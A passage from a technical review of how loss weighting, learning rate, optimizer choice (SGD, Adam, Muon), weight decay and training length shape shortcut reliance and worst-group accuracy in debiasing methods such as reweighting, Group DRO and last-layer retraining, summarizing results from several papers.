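In this regime, weighting also beats subsampling, which discards data that the classifier could use. With 20% rare examples, five examples per feature, and each class center two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for a balanced subsample.

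Applying the formula requires deciding what counts as a feature. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers, far more than the 532 images in a balanced retraining set for Waterbirds. If every number counts as a feature, the problem falls outside the formula's range. Stromberg and colleagues argue that most of these numbers carry little information, so they count only the directions that explain 99% of the variance, a method they describe as heuristic. For a hair-texture task on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, that left three directions. With 20 retraining images, of which 21% belong to the rare class, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight led to a clearly lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly equal, and neither was quite the best in practice.

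An earlier analysis recommends a correction in the opposite direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that inverse-frequency weights usually put too much emphasis on small groups, because the model then depends heavily on a few noisy examples. They work this out for a linear regression in which two groups differ only in their intercept. Let $p$ be the total weight given to the rare group as a share of all weight. The best choice is

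$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{test}} + \kappa\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\, p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the rare group's shares in training and test data, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\Delta$ the difference between the intercepts. The formula is a compromise between weighting for the test data, which removes bias, and not weighting at all, which minimizes variance. With 1,000 examples, 10 features, a rare group of 5%, balanced test data and $\sigma = \Delta = 1$, each rare example should count 13.5 times as much as a common one. Inverse frequency would give 19.

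The two formulas differ because Holstege and colleagues minimize the average loss on the test distribution, while Stromberg and colleagues minimize the worst-class error. The first objective allows some extra error in one group if that reduces variance overall, whereas the second leads to equalizing the classes. Their assumptions about loss and data differ too, so neither direction of correction is a general rule. Both corrections vanish as examples become plentiful relative to features, and both grow as the rare group gets smaller. The loss weight is therefore a hyperparameter worth tuning, even for a method as simple as reweighting. Holstege and colleagues optimized the weights on held-out data for several existing methods and found that accuracy generally improved and depended less on the other training settings.

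### Predictions for experiments

The theorems imply that reweighting should be more sensitive to stopping time and weight decay than subsampling is. Reweighting keeps every training example, so its effect fades as margins grow, whereas subsampling removes examples and so changes the maximum-margin classifier. In the model of Deng and colleagues, the shortcut receives no gradient from the start of training on a group-balanced subset, because the contributions of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples cancel.

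When a network can fit all its training data, the advantage of reweighting over ERM should shrink with longer training and weaker weight decay, while the advantage of subsampling should persist. Group DRO and the second stage of Just Train Twice also multiply losses by weights, so they should be sensitive to training time and weight decay in the same way. The difference between reweighting and subsampling should largely disappear with polynomial-tailed or tempered losses, and in last-layer retraining when the data are not separable. It may also be small in runs of ordinary length, because the effect of the weights fades only logarithmically with training time.

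Stopping both methods after the same number of epochs does not test this prediction fairly. At equal batch size, an epoch on a balanced subsample of Waterbirds has about 21 times fewer steps than one on the full training set, so the subsampled network could score worse just because it trained for fewer steps.

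## Experiments on learning rate and optimizer

In experiments on real networks, training at a higher learning rate often produces a network that relies less on the shortcut, even when networks trained at either rate classify every training example correctly. In the simplified models of shortcut learning, by contrast, a low learning rate mostly slows training, and extra steps can make up for it. The optimizer also matters, but whether a given optimizer helps or hurts depends on the data.

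### Learning rates up to the edge of divergence

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network over wide ranges of learning rates. Most of their experiments use six datasets with a built-in shortcut.

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut feature | Bias-conflicting share |
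|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Parity of a longer string of bits | Parity of a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | Shape of the object | Its quadrant in the image | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Its color | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photographed object | Handwritten digit beside it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Photographed object | Type of image corruption | 10% |

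They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a constant learning rate, with no penalty on the weights, until it classified all training examples correctly. They averaged results over at least three runs with different random seeds. They raised the learning rate until a run diverged or its accuracy dropped by more than 25% on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

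Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The main figures rescale every curve to the same height, which hides the size of the effect, but the supplement lists the lowest and highest accuracy for each network:

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Moon-star | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
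| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
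| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |

The effect ranges from zero to more than 50 points. On Colored MNIST, it grows with network size, from 3 points for the fully connected network to 31 for the ResNet-50. The flat result for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR comes from a narrow range of learning rates and an easier version of the data, in which 25% of the examples were bias-conflicting.

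The range of learning rates tested makes the trend look tidier than it would to someone tuning a network. The range ends at the rate where test accuracy collapses, so the results omit the harm done by higher rates. A researcher can find that limit only with validation data in which the shortcut fails. The lowest rate, 0.001, is so low for training a ResNet from scratch with plain SGD that a reasonable search would probably reject it. The gap between the lowest and highest accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to a badly chosen rate.

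Barsbey and colleagues also studied CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have no deliberately added shortcut. They used attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Networks trained at higher learning rates were more accurate and relied less on the background and on surface texture. This suggests that ordinary benchmarks contain shortcuts too, and that part of the known benefit of high learning rates comes from avoiding them.

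### Other settings with similar effects

Settings other than the learning rate can also produce these gains. Barsbey and colleagues varied six of them, one at a time, on a ResNet-18. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The L2 penalty is weight decay, and the L1 penalty uses the absolute size of the weights instead of their square. Focal loss reduces the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose close neighbors also have a low loss. The table shows the highest accuracy reached in each search.

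| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |

On Colored MNIST, the lowest accuracy in each of these searches was between 68% and 73%, so tuning any one of the seven settings alone could add roughly 20 points. Of the settings tuned alone, the learning rate gave the highest accuracy on two of the three datasets, but by small margins over the best alternative. Barsbey and colleagues favor high learning rates partly because they also make networks more compressible, meaning that the networks keep more of their accuracy after many neurons are removed. If the only goal is to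 reduce reliance on the shortcut, the learning rate has little advantage over the L2 penalty. Combining the two gave the best accuracy on all three datasets.

Some optimizer settings, such as momentum, also change the effective step size. With a momentum of 0.9, each gradient continues to affect later steps, and its total effect is ten times that of the original step (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). A learning rate of 0.01 with this momentum therefore moves the weights about as far in the long run as a rate of 0.1 without it. Readers can't determine the effective step size if a paper reports only the learning rate.

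### Confident mistakes as the proposed mechanism

According to Barsbey and colleagues, high learning rates work by making the network very confident in its mistakes on bias-conflicting examples. Networks learn the shortcut early at any rate, but at a high rate the weights and logits then grow quickly, so these confident mistakes soon appear. The few bias-conflicting examples come to dominate the loss, much as if they had been given a larger loss weight.

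A calculation for two classes shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the network follows the shortcut completely, with a margin of $m$ on bias-aligned examples and $-m$ on bias-conflicting ones. Under the logistic loss, an aligned example then has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ and a conflicting one a loss of $\ln(1+e^{m})$. If the conflicting examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, their share of the total loss is

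$$\frac{\varepsilon \ln(1+e^{m})}{\varepsilon \ln(1+e^{m}) + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1+e^{-m})}$$

What moves the weights, however, is the gradient. Its size for each example is the slope of the loss, which is $1/(1+e^{m})$ for aligned examples and $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for conflicting ones. The conflicting examples' share of the total pull is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, e^{m}}{\varepsilon\, e^{m} + (1-\varepsilon)}$$

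With 2.5% conflicting examples, as in Colored MNIST, the two shares are:

| Logit size $m$ | Share of the loss | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 3.66 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The gradient share is lower because the loss on a wrong answer keeps growing with $m$, while its slope never exceeds 1. On a right answer, loss and slope both shrink like $e^{-m}$. At $m$ = 5, a conflicting example has a loss of 5.0 but a slope of only 0.99, so the loss overstates the example's influence on the weights about fivefold. Barsbey and colleagues prove that when all logits are multiplied by $k$, the ratio of conflicting to aligned loss grows in proportion to $k\,e^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the margin on aligned examples before scaling. The factor $k$ in front of the exponential comes from the same growth in loss without a matching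 growth in slope.

The row for 3.66 suggests why step size should matter. A shortcut-only classifier has its lowest loss at this margin, $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The shortcut grows below this margin, where aligned examples contribute more of the gradient, and shrinks above it, where conflicting examples contribute more. In this simple model, training in very small steps brings the margin toward 3.66 and no further, so only steps large enough to overshoot can give the conflicting examples most of the gradient. A real network at a low rate can also reduce its loss by memorizing the conflicting images while keeping the shortcut, as Barsbey and colleagues propose.

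Their main evidence for the mechanism is a close correlation, across runs of a ResNet-18, between accuracy without the shortcut and the largest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training. They also followed individual neurons on Colored MNIST. At a high learning rate, nearly all neurons that responded more to the digit's class than to its color after about ten steps still did so at the end, whereas those that responded more to color often changed. In one network, single large updates abruptly reduced a neuron's reliance on color. These observations fit the mechanism, but a higher learning rate changes many things at once, so enlarging the logits at a fixed rate would be a more direct test.

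The same team found evidence against a rival explanation from Puli and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that high learning rates keep a network away from the maximum-margin solution and closer to one with equal margins on all examples. If so, the average losses on aligned and conflicting examples should be more alike at high rates, but the team found them more alike at low rates on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST.

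### Fixed schedules and pretrained networks

Most researchers train for a set number of epochs, but Barsbey and colleagues continued each run until it had fit the training data. This ensures that runs with low learning rates do not score badly just because they are unfinished. When they trained further, until the loss fell below 0.00001, accuracy hardly changed at either low or high rates. The effect should therefore also appear with a fixed number of epochs if the slowest run has time to converge. On a shorter schedule, a low-rate run may be undertrained, and its score will then reflect both the low rate and the undertraining.

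The learning rate early in training seems to matter most. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 started at a rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.001 after a chosen number of steps. About 1,000 steps at the high rate, or two epochs with batches of 100, gave almost the full benefit. On Colored MNIST, the pattern also held when each starting rate was divided by ten after 1,000 steps. A schedule that lowers the rate over time can therefore keep the advantage if it starts high enough.

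Pretrained networks show a smaller effect. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the CelebA photographs. Its worst-group accuracy varied by about 7 points, from 40.9% to 48.2%, over a thousandfold range of learning rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. They describe gender as the class and hair color as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual CelebA task, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers. They report a similar trend on Waterbirds, but their table of accuracy ranges has no entry for it.

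Other teams' results on Waterbirds do not support a rule that higher learning rates are better. Idrissi's team got a much better ERM score than Izmailov's with a rate 30 times lower, although other settings also differed. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) is one of the few papers to show how a debiasing method responds to its settings. When it varied the pretraining settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA dropped sharply at a learning rate of 0.00001 and otherwise changed little. The learning rate for the classification stage stayed at 0.001 throughout.

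### SGD and Adam

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient barely moves. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v + \delta}}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\delta$ is a small constant. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient $g$ and $\hat v$ equals $g^2$, so if $\delta$ is negligible, every weight moves by $\eta$, whether its gradient is 1 or 0.001. The same learning rate therefore generally produces different step sizes under the two optimizers.

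*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), the largest early comparison, favored SGD. It searched widely over hyperparameters and examined more than 20,000 trained models on image and text tasks whose test data differ from the training data. The best variant of SGD beat the best adaptive optimizer (Adam or the related RMSProp) on 10 of 12 tasks. On the Backgrounds Challenge, which places objects on backgrounds from other images, SGD with momentum reached 80.1% and Adam 77.9%.

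The ranking reversed on Naganuma and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, where Adam reached 73.9% accuracy and RMSProp 89.3%, against 34% to 41% for the SGD variants. This is weak evidence that adaptive optimizers learn the core feature. Some labels in the dataset are deliberately wrong, and they say a model that has learned the true rule can reach at most 85%, which RMSProp exceeded. They attribute the result to the networks memorizing the training labels, which kept them from learning the color. They also picked the best models using test data.

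Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about Adam in *The Rich and the Simple*. They proved that when a small network is trained on artificial data, gradient descent makes it rely on a single input, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient makes it rely on two and learn a more accurate, bent boundary. They also trained a two-layer network to distinguish images of the digit 0 from those of 1 and 2, with a small corner patch colored red for the first class and green for the second. When they swapped the colors at test time, the network trained with Adam scored 86% and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6%.

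They also compared the optimizers on several other tasks, with unequal amounts of tuning. Each image in the Dominoes dataset shows a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The Boolean task uses the staircase functions that Qiu's team studied, and the last two datasets consist of text.

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam | Rates tried for SGD | Rates tried for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored patch, colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
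| Dominoes, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Boolean functions, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% | A sweep | A sweep |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 | 0.001 | Two |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 | 0.0001 | Two |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 0.001 | Two |
| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 | 0.001 | Two |

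On the two image benchmarks with pretrained networks, the differences between optimizers are smaller than the spread between runs. On Dominoes the gap is clear, but SGD ran at 0.001, the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried for a ResNet-18 on their ten-class version of the task. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 48% across the range of rates, so a higher rate might have closed part of the gap. The Boolean experiment is the fairest of the seven because each optimizer ran at the best rate from its own sweep. Even there, Adam's lead depends on the network's initialization. It was 8.3 points with one random initialization and 1.7 points with PyTorch's default.

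Two teams got opposite results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam beat SGD by 26 points, while Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD with momentum beat Adam by 11 points (57.7% against 46.8%). The teams used different language models and accuracy measures, but they also searched hyperparameters differently. Vasudeva and colleagues tried a single learning rate for SGD and chose to run it without momentum, whereas Naganuma and colleagues tuned every optimizer with an automated search.

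Whether Adam differs from SGD with momentum depends on the range searched for its constant $\delta$. If $\delta$ is much larger than $\hat v$, the two behave alike. Naganuma and colleagues point out that Adam can therefore never do worse than SGD when the search over $\delta$ is unrestricted. They kept $\delta$ in a range where Adam still adapts to each weight, and they attribute much of the disagreement among earlier optimizer studies to differences in search.

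### Features learned one by one or all at once

Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, helps explain why neither SGD nor Adam is always the safer choice. It treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon adjusts the update to a weight matrix so that all the update's singular values are approximately 1. Weak directions therefore get about as large a step as strong ones, just as Adam gives similar steps to weights with weak and strong gradients.

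Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the two kinds of learning in a two-layer linear network, where formulas describe the whole course of training. Let $s$ be the strength of a feature in the data and $a(t)$ how much of it the network has learned by time $t$. Up to the choice of time units, gradient descent and a simplified Muon follow

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{da}{dt} = a\,(s-a), \qquad \text{simplified Muon: } a(t) = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

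If a network learns one feature of strength 4 and another of strength 1 by gradient descent, both starting at $a$ = 0.001, it has learned 98% of the strong feature and 2% of the weak one at $t$ = 3. It doesn't learn half of the weak feature until $t$ = 6.9. Under simplified Muon, both features grow at the same speed, so the network has fully learned the weak feature at $t$ = 1, but only a quarter of the strong one.

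To test this on a real network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel, whose position indicated the digit, to every MNIST training image. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs, using the best learning rate for each optimizer from a sweep, and tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. With SGD, the network relied on the digit's shape for much longer than with Muon and still favored it at the end, whereas with Muon it began using the pixel earlier and ended up favoring it. The SGD network still favored shape when trained for 100 epochs.

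On images without the shortcut, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but lower when it was bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, a setup closer to the usual benchmarks. Adam also did worse than SGD when the shortcut was weak.

This accounts for the apparent conflict with Vasudeva and colleagues. SGD learns the stronger feature first. If the shortcut is stronger, as the colored patch probably was, SGD leads the network to rely on it, and an optimizer that learns all the features at once does better. If the core feature is stronger, SGD leads the network to rely on that instead, while Adam and Muon also learn the shortcut. This explanation is partly a guess, since nobody has measured the strength of the patch and the pixel on a common scale. But there is theoretical support for treating Adam and Muon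 alike, because in a simple linear network, a version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients follows the same equations as a simplified version of Muon.

Batch size complicates matters further. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches can make Muon learn features one by one again. In their model, each feature's step depends only on the sign of a noisy gradient. If the true gradient is $g$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average step is

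$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which is nearly a straight line close to zero and levels off at 1. Compare gradients of 1 and 0.1. With $\sigma$ = 0.05, the average steps are 1.00 and 0.95, so both features grow at about the same speed. With $\sigma$ = 10, the steps are 0.080 and 0.008, and the stronger feature again moves ten times as fast.

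Jacobs and Burkholz tested this idea on matrix reconstruction, image transformers and language models, but not on shortcuts. In their tests, smaller batches led to simpler internal representations. In the pixel experiment, batches of 64 were evidently not small enough to stop Muon from picking up the pixel early. Vasudeva and colleagues saw a related effect with Adam, whose boundary was straighter and closer to SGD's with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

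### Consequences for comparing methods

Suppose a debiasing method scores 85% on Colored MNIST with a ResNet-18. It would appear to gain about 17 points over the lowest ERM result of Barsbey and colleagues (68.3%), but it would fall more than 6 points below their highest (91.5%). They recommend high learning rates as a strong baseline for any new method, but they did not rerun any debiasing method across the same rates. Their results therefore show how much a weak baseline can inflate a gain, but not how much of any published gain would remain if both methods were tuned over the same rates.

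Each method needs its own search over learning rates, because the same high rate may not suit both. A high rate that improves ERM could weaken Just Train Twice, whose first network has to follow the shortcut, and Idrissi et al. found that reweighting did better at small learning rates.

The optimizer should also be tuned, but researchers often take it from earlier work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tunes learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every method, but always uses SGD with a momentum of 0.9. The paper reports checking such inherited settings on ERM and finding no significantly better configuration, but a check on ERM alone cannot show whether another optimizer would work better for the debiasing methods. If a new method is trained with Adam and its baseline score comes from an older paper that used SGD, the difference between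 the scores includes the effect of the optimizer, which can favor either method.

A search also has to be wide enough to show that accuracy falls on both sides of the chosen learning rate. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam on the image benchmarks, 0.00001 and 0.0001. The lower rate worked better on Waterbirds and the higher rate on CelebA, so in both cases a better rate may have been just outside the grid.

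## Experiments on training length, weight decay and loss weights

Training length and weight decay largely determine whether loss weights have any effect. Experiments since 2019 have repeatedly shown this for reweighting and Group DRO, while the same settings often have the opposite effect on ERM.

### Loss weights over a thousand epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. By reducing the loss weight of one class, they created 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and used nine random seeds per weighting. The data had no deliberate shortcut or class imbalance for the weights to correct, so the experiment tested only whether the weights changed the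 share of test images that the network labeled as dogs.

The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the share of images labeled as dogs was no longer clearly related to them, and all the unregularized networks had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%. Byrd and Lipton also compared predictions image by image. They took a majority vote of the nine seeds for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on an image's label. Networks with the same weights but different seeds agreed 78% of the time. The majority vote raises the 82% figure because it averages out some of the randomness between seeds, but the weights evidently mattered little more than the seed did.

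The effect of the weights faded slowly, long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. On a paraphrase recognition task, the language model BERT's predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, although researchers usually fine-tune it for three or four. The cat-and-dog runs lasted 625,000 steps, compared with about 11,400 for 300 epochs of Waterbirds in batches of 128. Many practical runs therefore end before the effect has fully faded. This slow fading fits the logarithmic rate that theory predicts.

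Byrd and Lipton then added regularization. Weight decay of 0.001 restored some of the effect of the loss weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The theory would suggest this, because weight decay keeps the logits small and dropout does not. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network to a standard mean and spread, was harder to explain. After 1,000 epochs, the loss weights still affected a residual network with batch normalization but not the same network without it, though the logits had grown large in both. The ResNet-50 that most teams use on Waterbirds contains batch normalization, so the effect of loss weights may never fade completely there.

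Subsampling had a different effect, as the maximum-margin argument predicts. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and loss weights did not correct the imbalance. They concluded that subsampling might be a better remedy when data are plentiful. They also pointed out that the strength of the correction from reweighting depends on the weights, the weight decay and the stopping time, and that nobody had a principled way to choose all three together.

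### Group DRO with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues found the same dependence in their own method, Group DRO, on data with shortcuts. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the class is hair color and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in the training and test data.

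| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual weight decay, 300 epochs | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay (1.0) | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual weight decay, 50 epochs | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
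| CelebA, strong weight decay (0.1) | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

A network that classifies every training example correctly has almost no loss left in any group, so it is close to optimal for both Group DRO and ERM, even if it does badly on new examples from the rare groups. As expected, the two methods gave nearly the same result on CelebA and MultiNLI after long training. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM although both fit the training data perfectly, an exception the paper's summary omits. Group DRO's changing group weights may have influenced training before the losses approached zero.

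Under strong weight decay, neither ERM nor group DRO can fit all the training data. ERM loses accuracy on the rare groups, because they contribute little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, its worst-group training accuracy is 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO keeps 97.5% accuracy on its worst training group but loses some accuracy on the common groups. Stopping after one epoch has a similar effect on both methods.

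The right kind of regularization depends on the network. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with seven strengths of weight decay from 0.01 to 10, and none improved worst-group accuracy over no weight decay. Shorter training raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 11 points but did not change ERM's.

Regularization also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of minimizing the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues included plain reweighting in a further search over weight decay and stopping epoch.

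| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, tuned reweighting achieved about 87% of Group DRO's gain over ERM. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others. Group DRO had one more setting to tune, the adjustment for group size. To limit this advantage, the team tuned that setting at only one strength of weight decay.

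### Features learned and features used

Low worst-group accuracy after long training could mean that the network has lost the core feature, or that it still computes the feature but gives it too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues separated these possibilities by retraining only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. If accuracy recovers, the network still computed the core feature before retraining. The next table shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining, for networks trained to the end and for networks stopped when their worst-group accuracy on held-out data was highest.

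| Training method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, full length | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Reweighting, full length | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Reweighting, stopped early | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

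The "before" columns confirm that loss weights lose their effect during training in networks with a real shortcut. After 100 epochs on Waterbirds, a reweighted network was no better than an ordinary one, and on CelebA its lead had shrunk from about 40 points to five. Group DRO lost 22 to 24 points on each dataset when trained to the end. However, Izmailov and colleagues chose its settings by its early-stopped accuracy, so other settings might have worked better for full-length training.

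Retraining removes nearly all these differences. The ten results ranged from 44% to 91% before retraining and from 85% to 91% after it. Early stopping and Group DRO therefore mostly change how the last layer uses the features. Retraining did not improve the best Group DRO networks on Waterbirds, which suggests that their last layer was already close to optimal for their features.

The team also evaluated ERM networks after each epoch. On every dataset, five epochs or fewer were enough to reach nearly the best accuracy after retraining. Training for longer changed that accuracy little, even when it lowered the original network's worst-group accuracy. Group DRO was less stable on Waterbirds, where its accuracy after retraining declined with longer training, though by less than its accuracy before retraining.

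Five epochs are enough partly because these networks have already learned many useful features in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a last layer on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, higher than some specialized methods achieve by training the whole network. On MultiNLI, where BERT's pretrained features are less suited to the task, the same test gave 37.4% before fine-tuning and 73.8% after it. Experiments on Waterbirds with a pretrained network therefore show little about how training length affects the learning of a core feature.

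The best weight decay also depends on whether the last layer is retrained. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the strengths tried, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after the last layer was retrained. A team that chose weight decay by the original network's worst-group accuracy would therefore reject the setting that produced the best features.

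### Penalties that are too strong

Stronger weight decay does not necessarily remove the shortcut before other information. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with increasing weight decay, then fitted two new last layers to each network's features, one to predict the class and the other to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word.

| Weight decay | Worst group, original network | Worst group, retrained last layer | Worst group, predicting the shortcut |
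|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 53.0% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 3, the core feature became harder to read from the network, while the shortcut became easier to read. The shortcut also became harder to read only at weight decays of 10 and above. One explanation consistent with the theory is that a heavy penalty limits the network to simple features, and the presence of the word "never" is a simpler feature than the meaning of two sentences.

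Penalties aimed directly at the shortcut carry a related risk, because the shortcut and the core feature occur together. Consider CORAL, a method that penalizes differences between environments, such as backgrounds, in the mean and covariance of a network's hidden activations. Suppose that one hidden unit responds to the bird alone, with an activation of $D$ for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. In the Waterbirds training data, 85.2% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. The mean activations therefore differ by

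$$0.852\,D - 0.016\,D = 0.836\,D$$

This unit does not respond to the background, but its penalty is almost as large as that of a unit that detects water. A very large penalty weight will make training reduce $D$ or make the network use the background in reverse to cancel the difference. Comparing backgrounds within each class would avoid the problem, because the unit's mean would then be the same on land and on water.

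Published scores are rarely enough to isolate this kind of damage. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) included CORAL as a comparison method and searched penalty weights from 0.003 to 300. Compared with the ordinary baseline, CORAL raised worst-group accuracy from 37.1% to 60.4% on Waterbirds, but on CelebA accuracy fell from 51.7% to 27.6%. Missing class weights, rather than an unsuitable penalty, may explain most of the drop on CelebA, because the baseline gave both classes equal weight in the loss and CORAL did not. Just Train Twice, which also lacked class weights in this comparison, fell to 28.3%.

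### The two extra settings of Just Train Twice

In Just Train Twice, training length is part of the method, because the number of epochs $T$ in the first training run determines which images receive extra weight in the second. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds and found the best results between 40 and 60.

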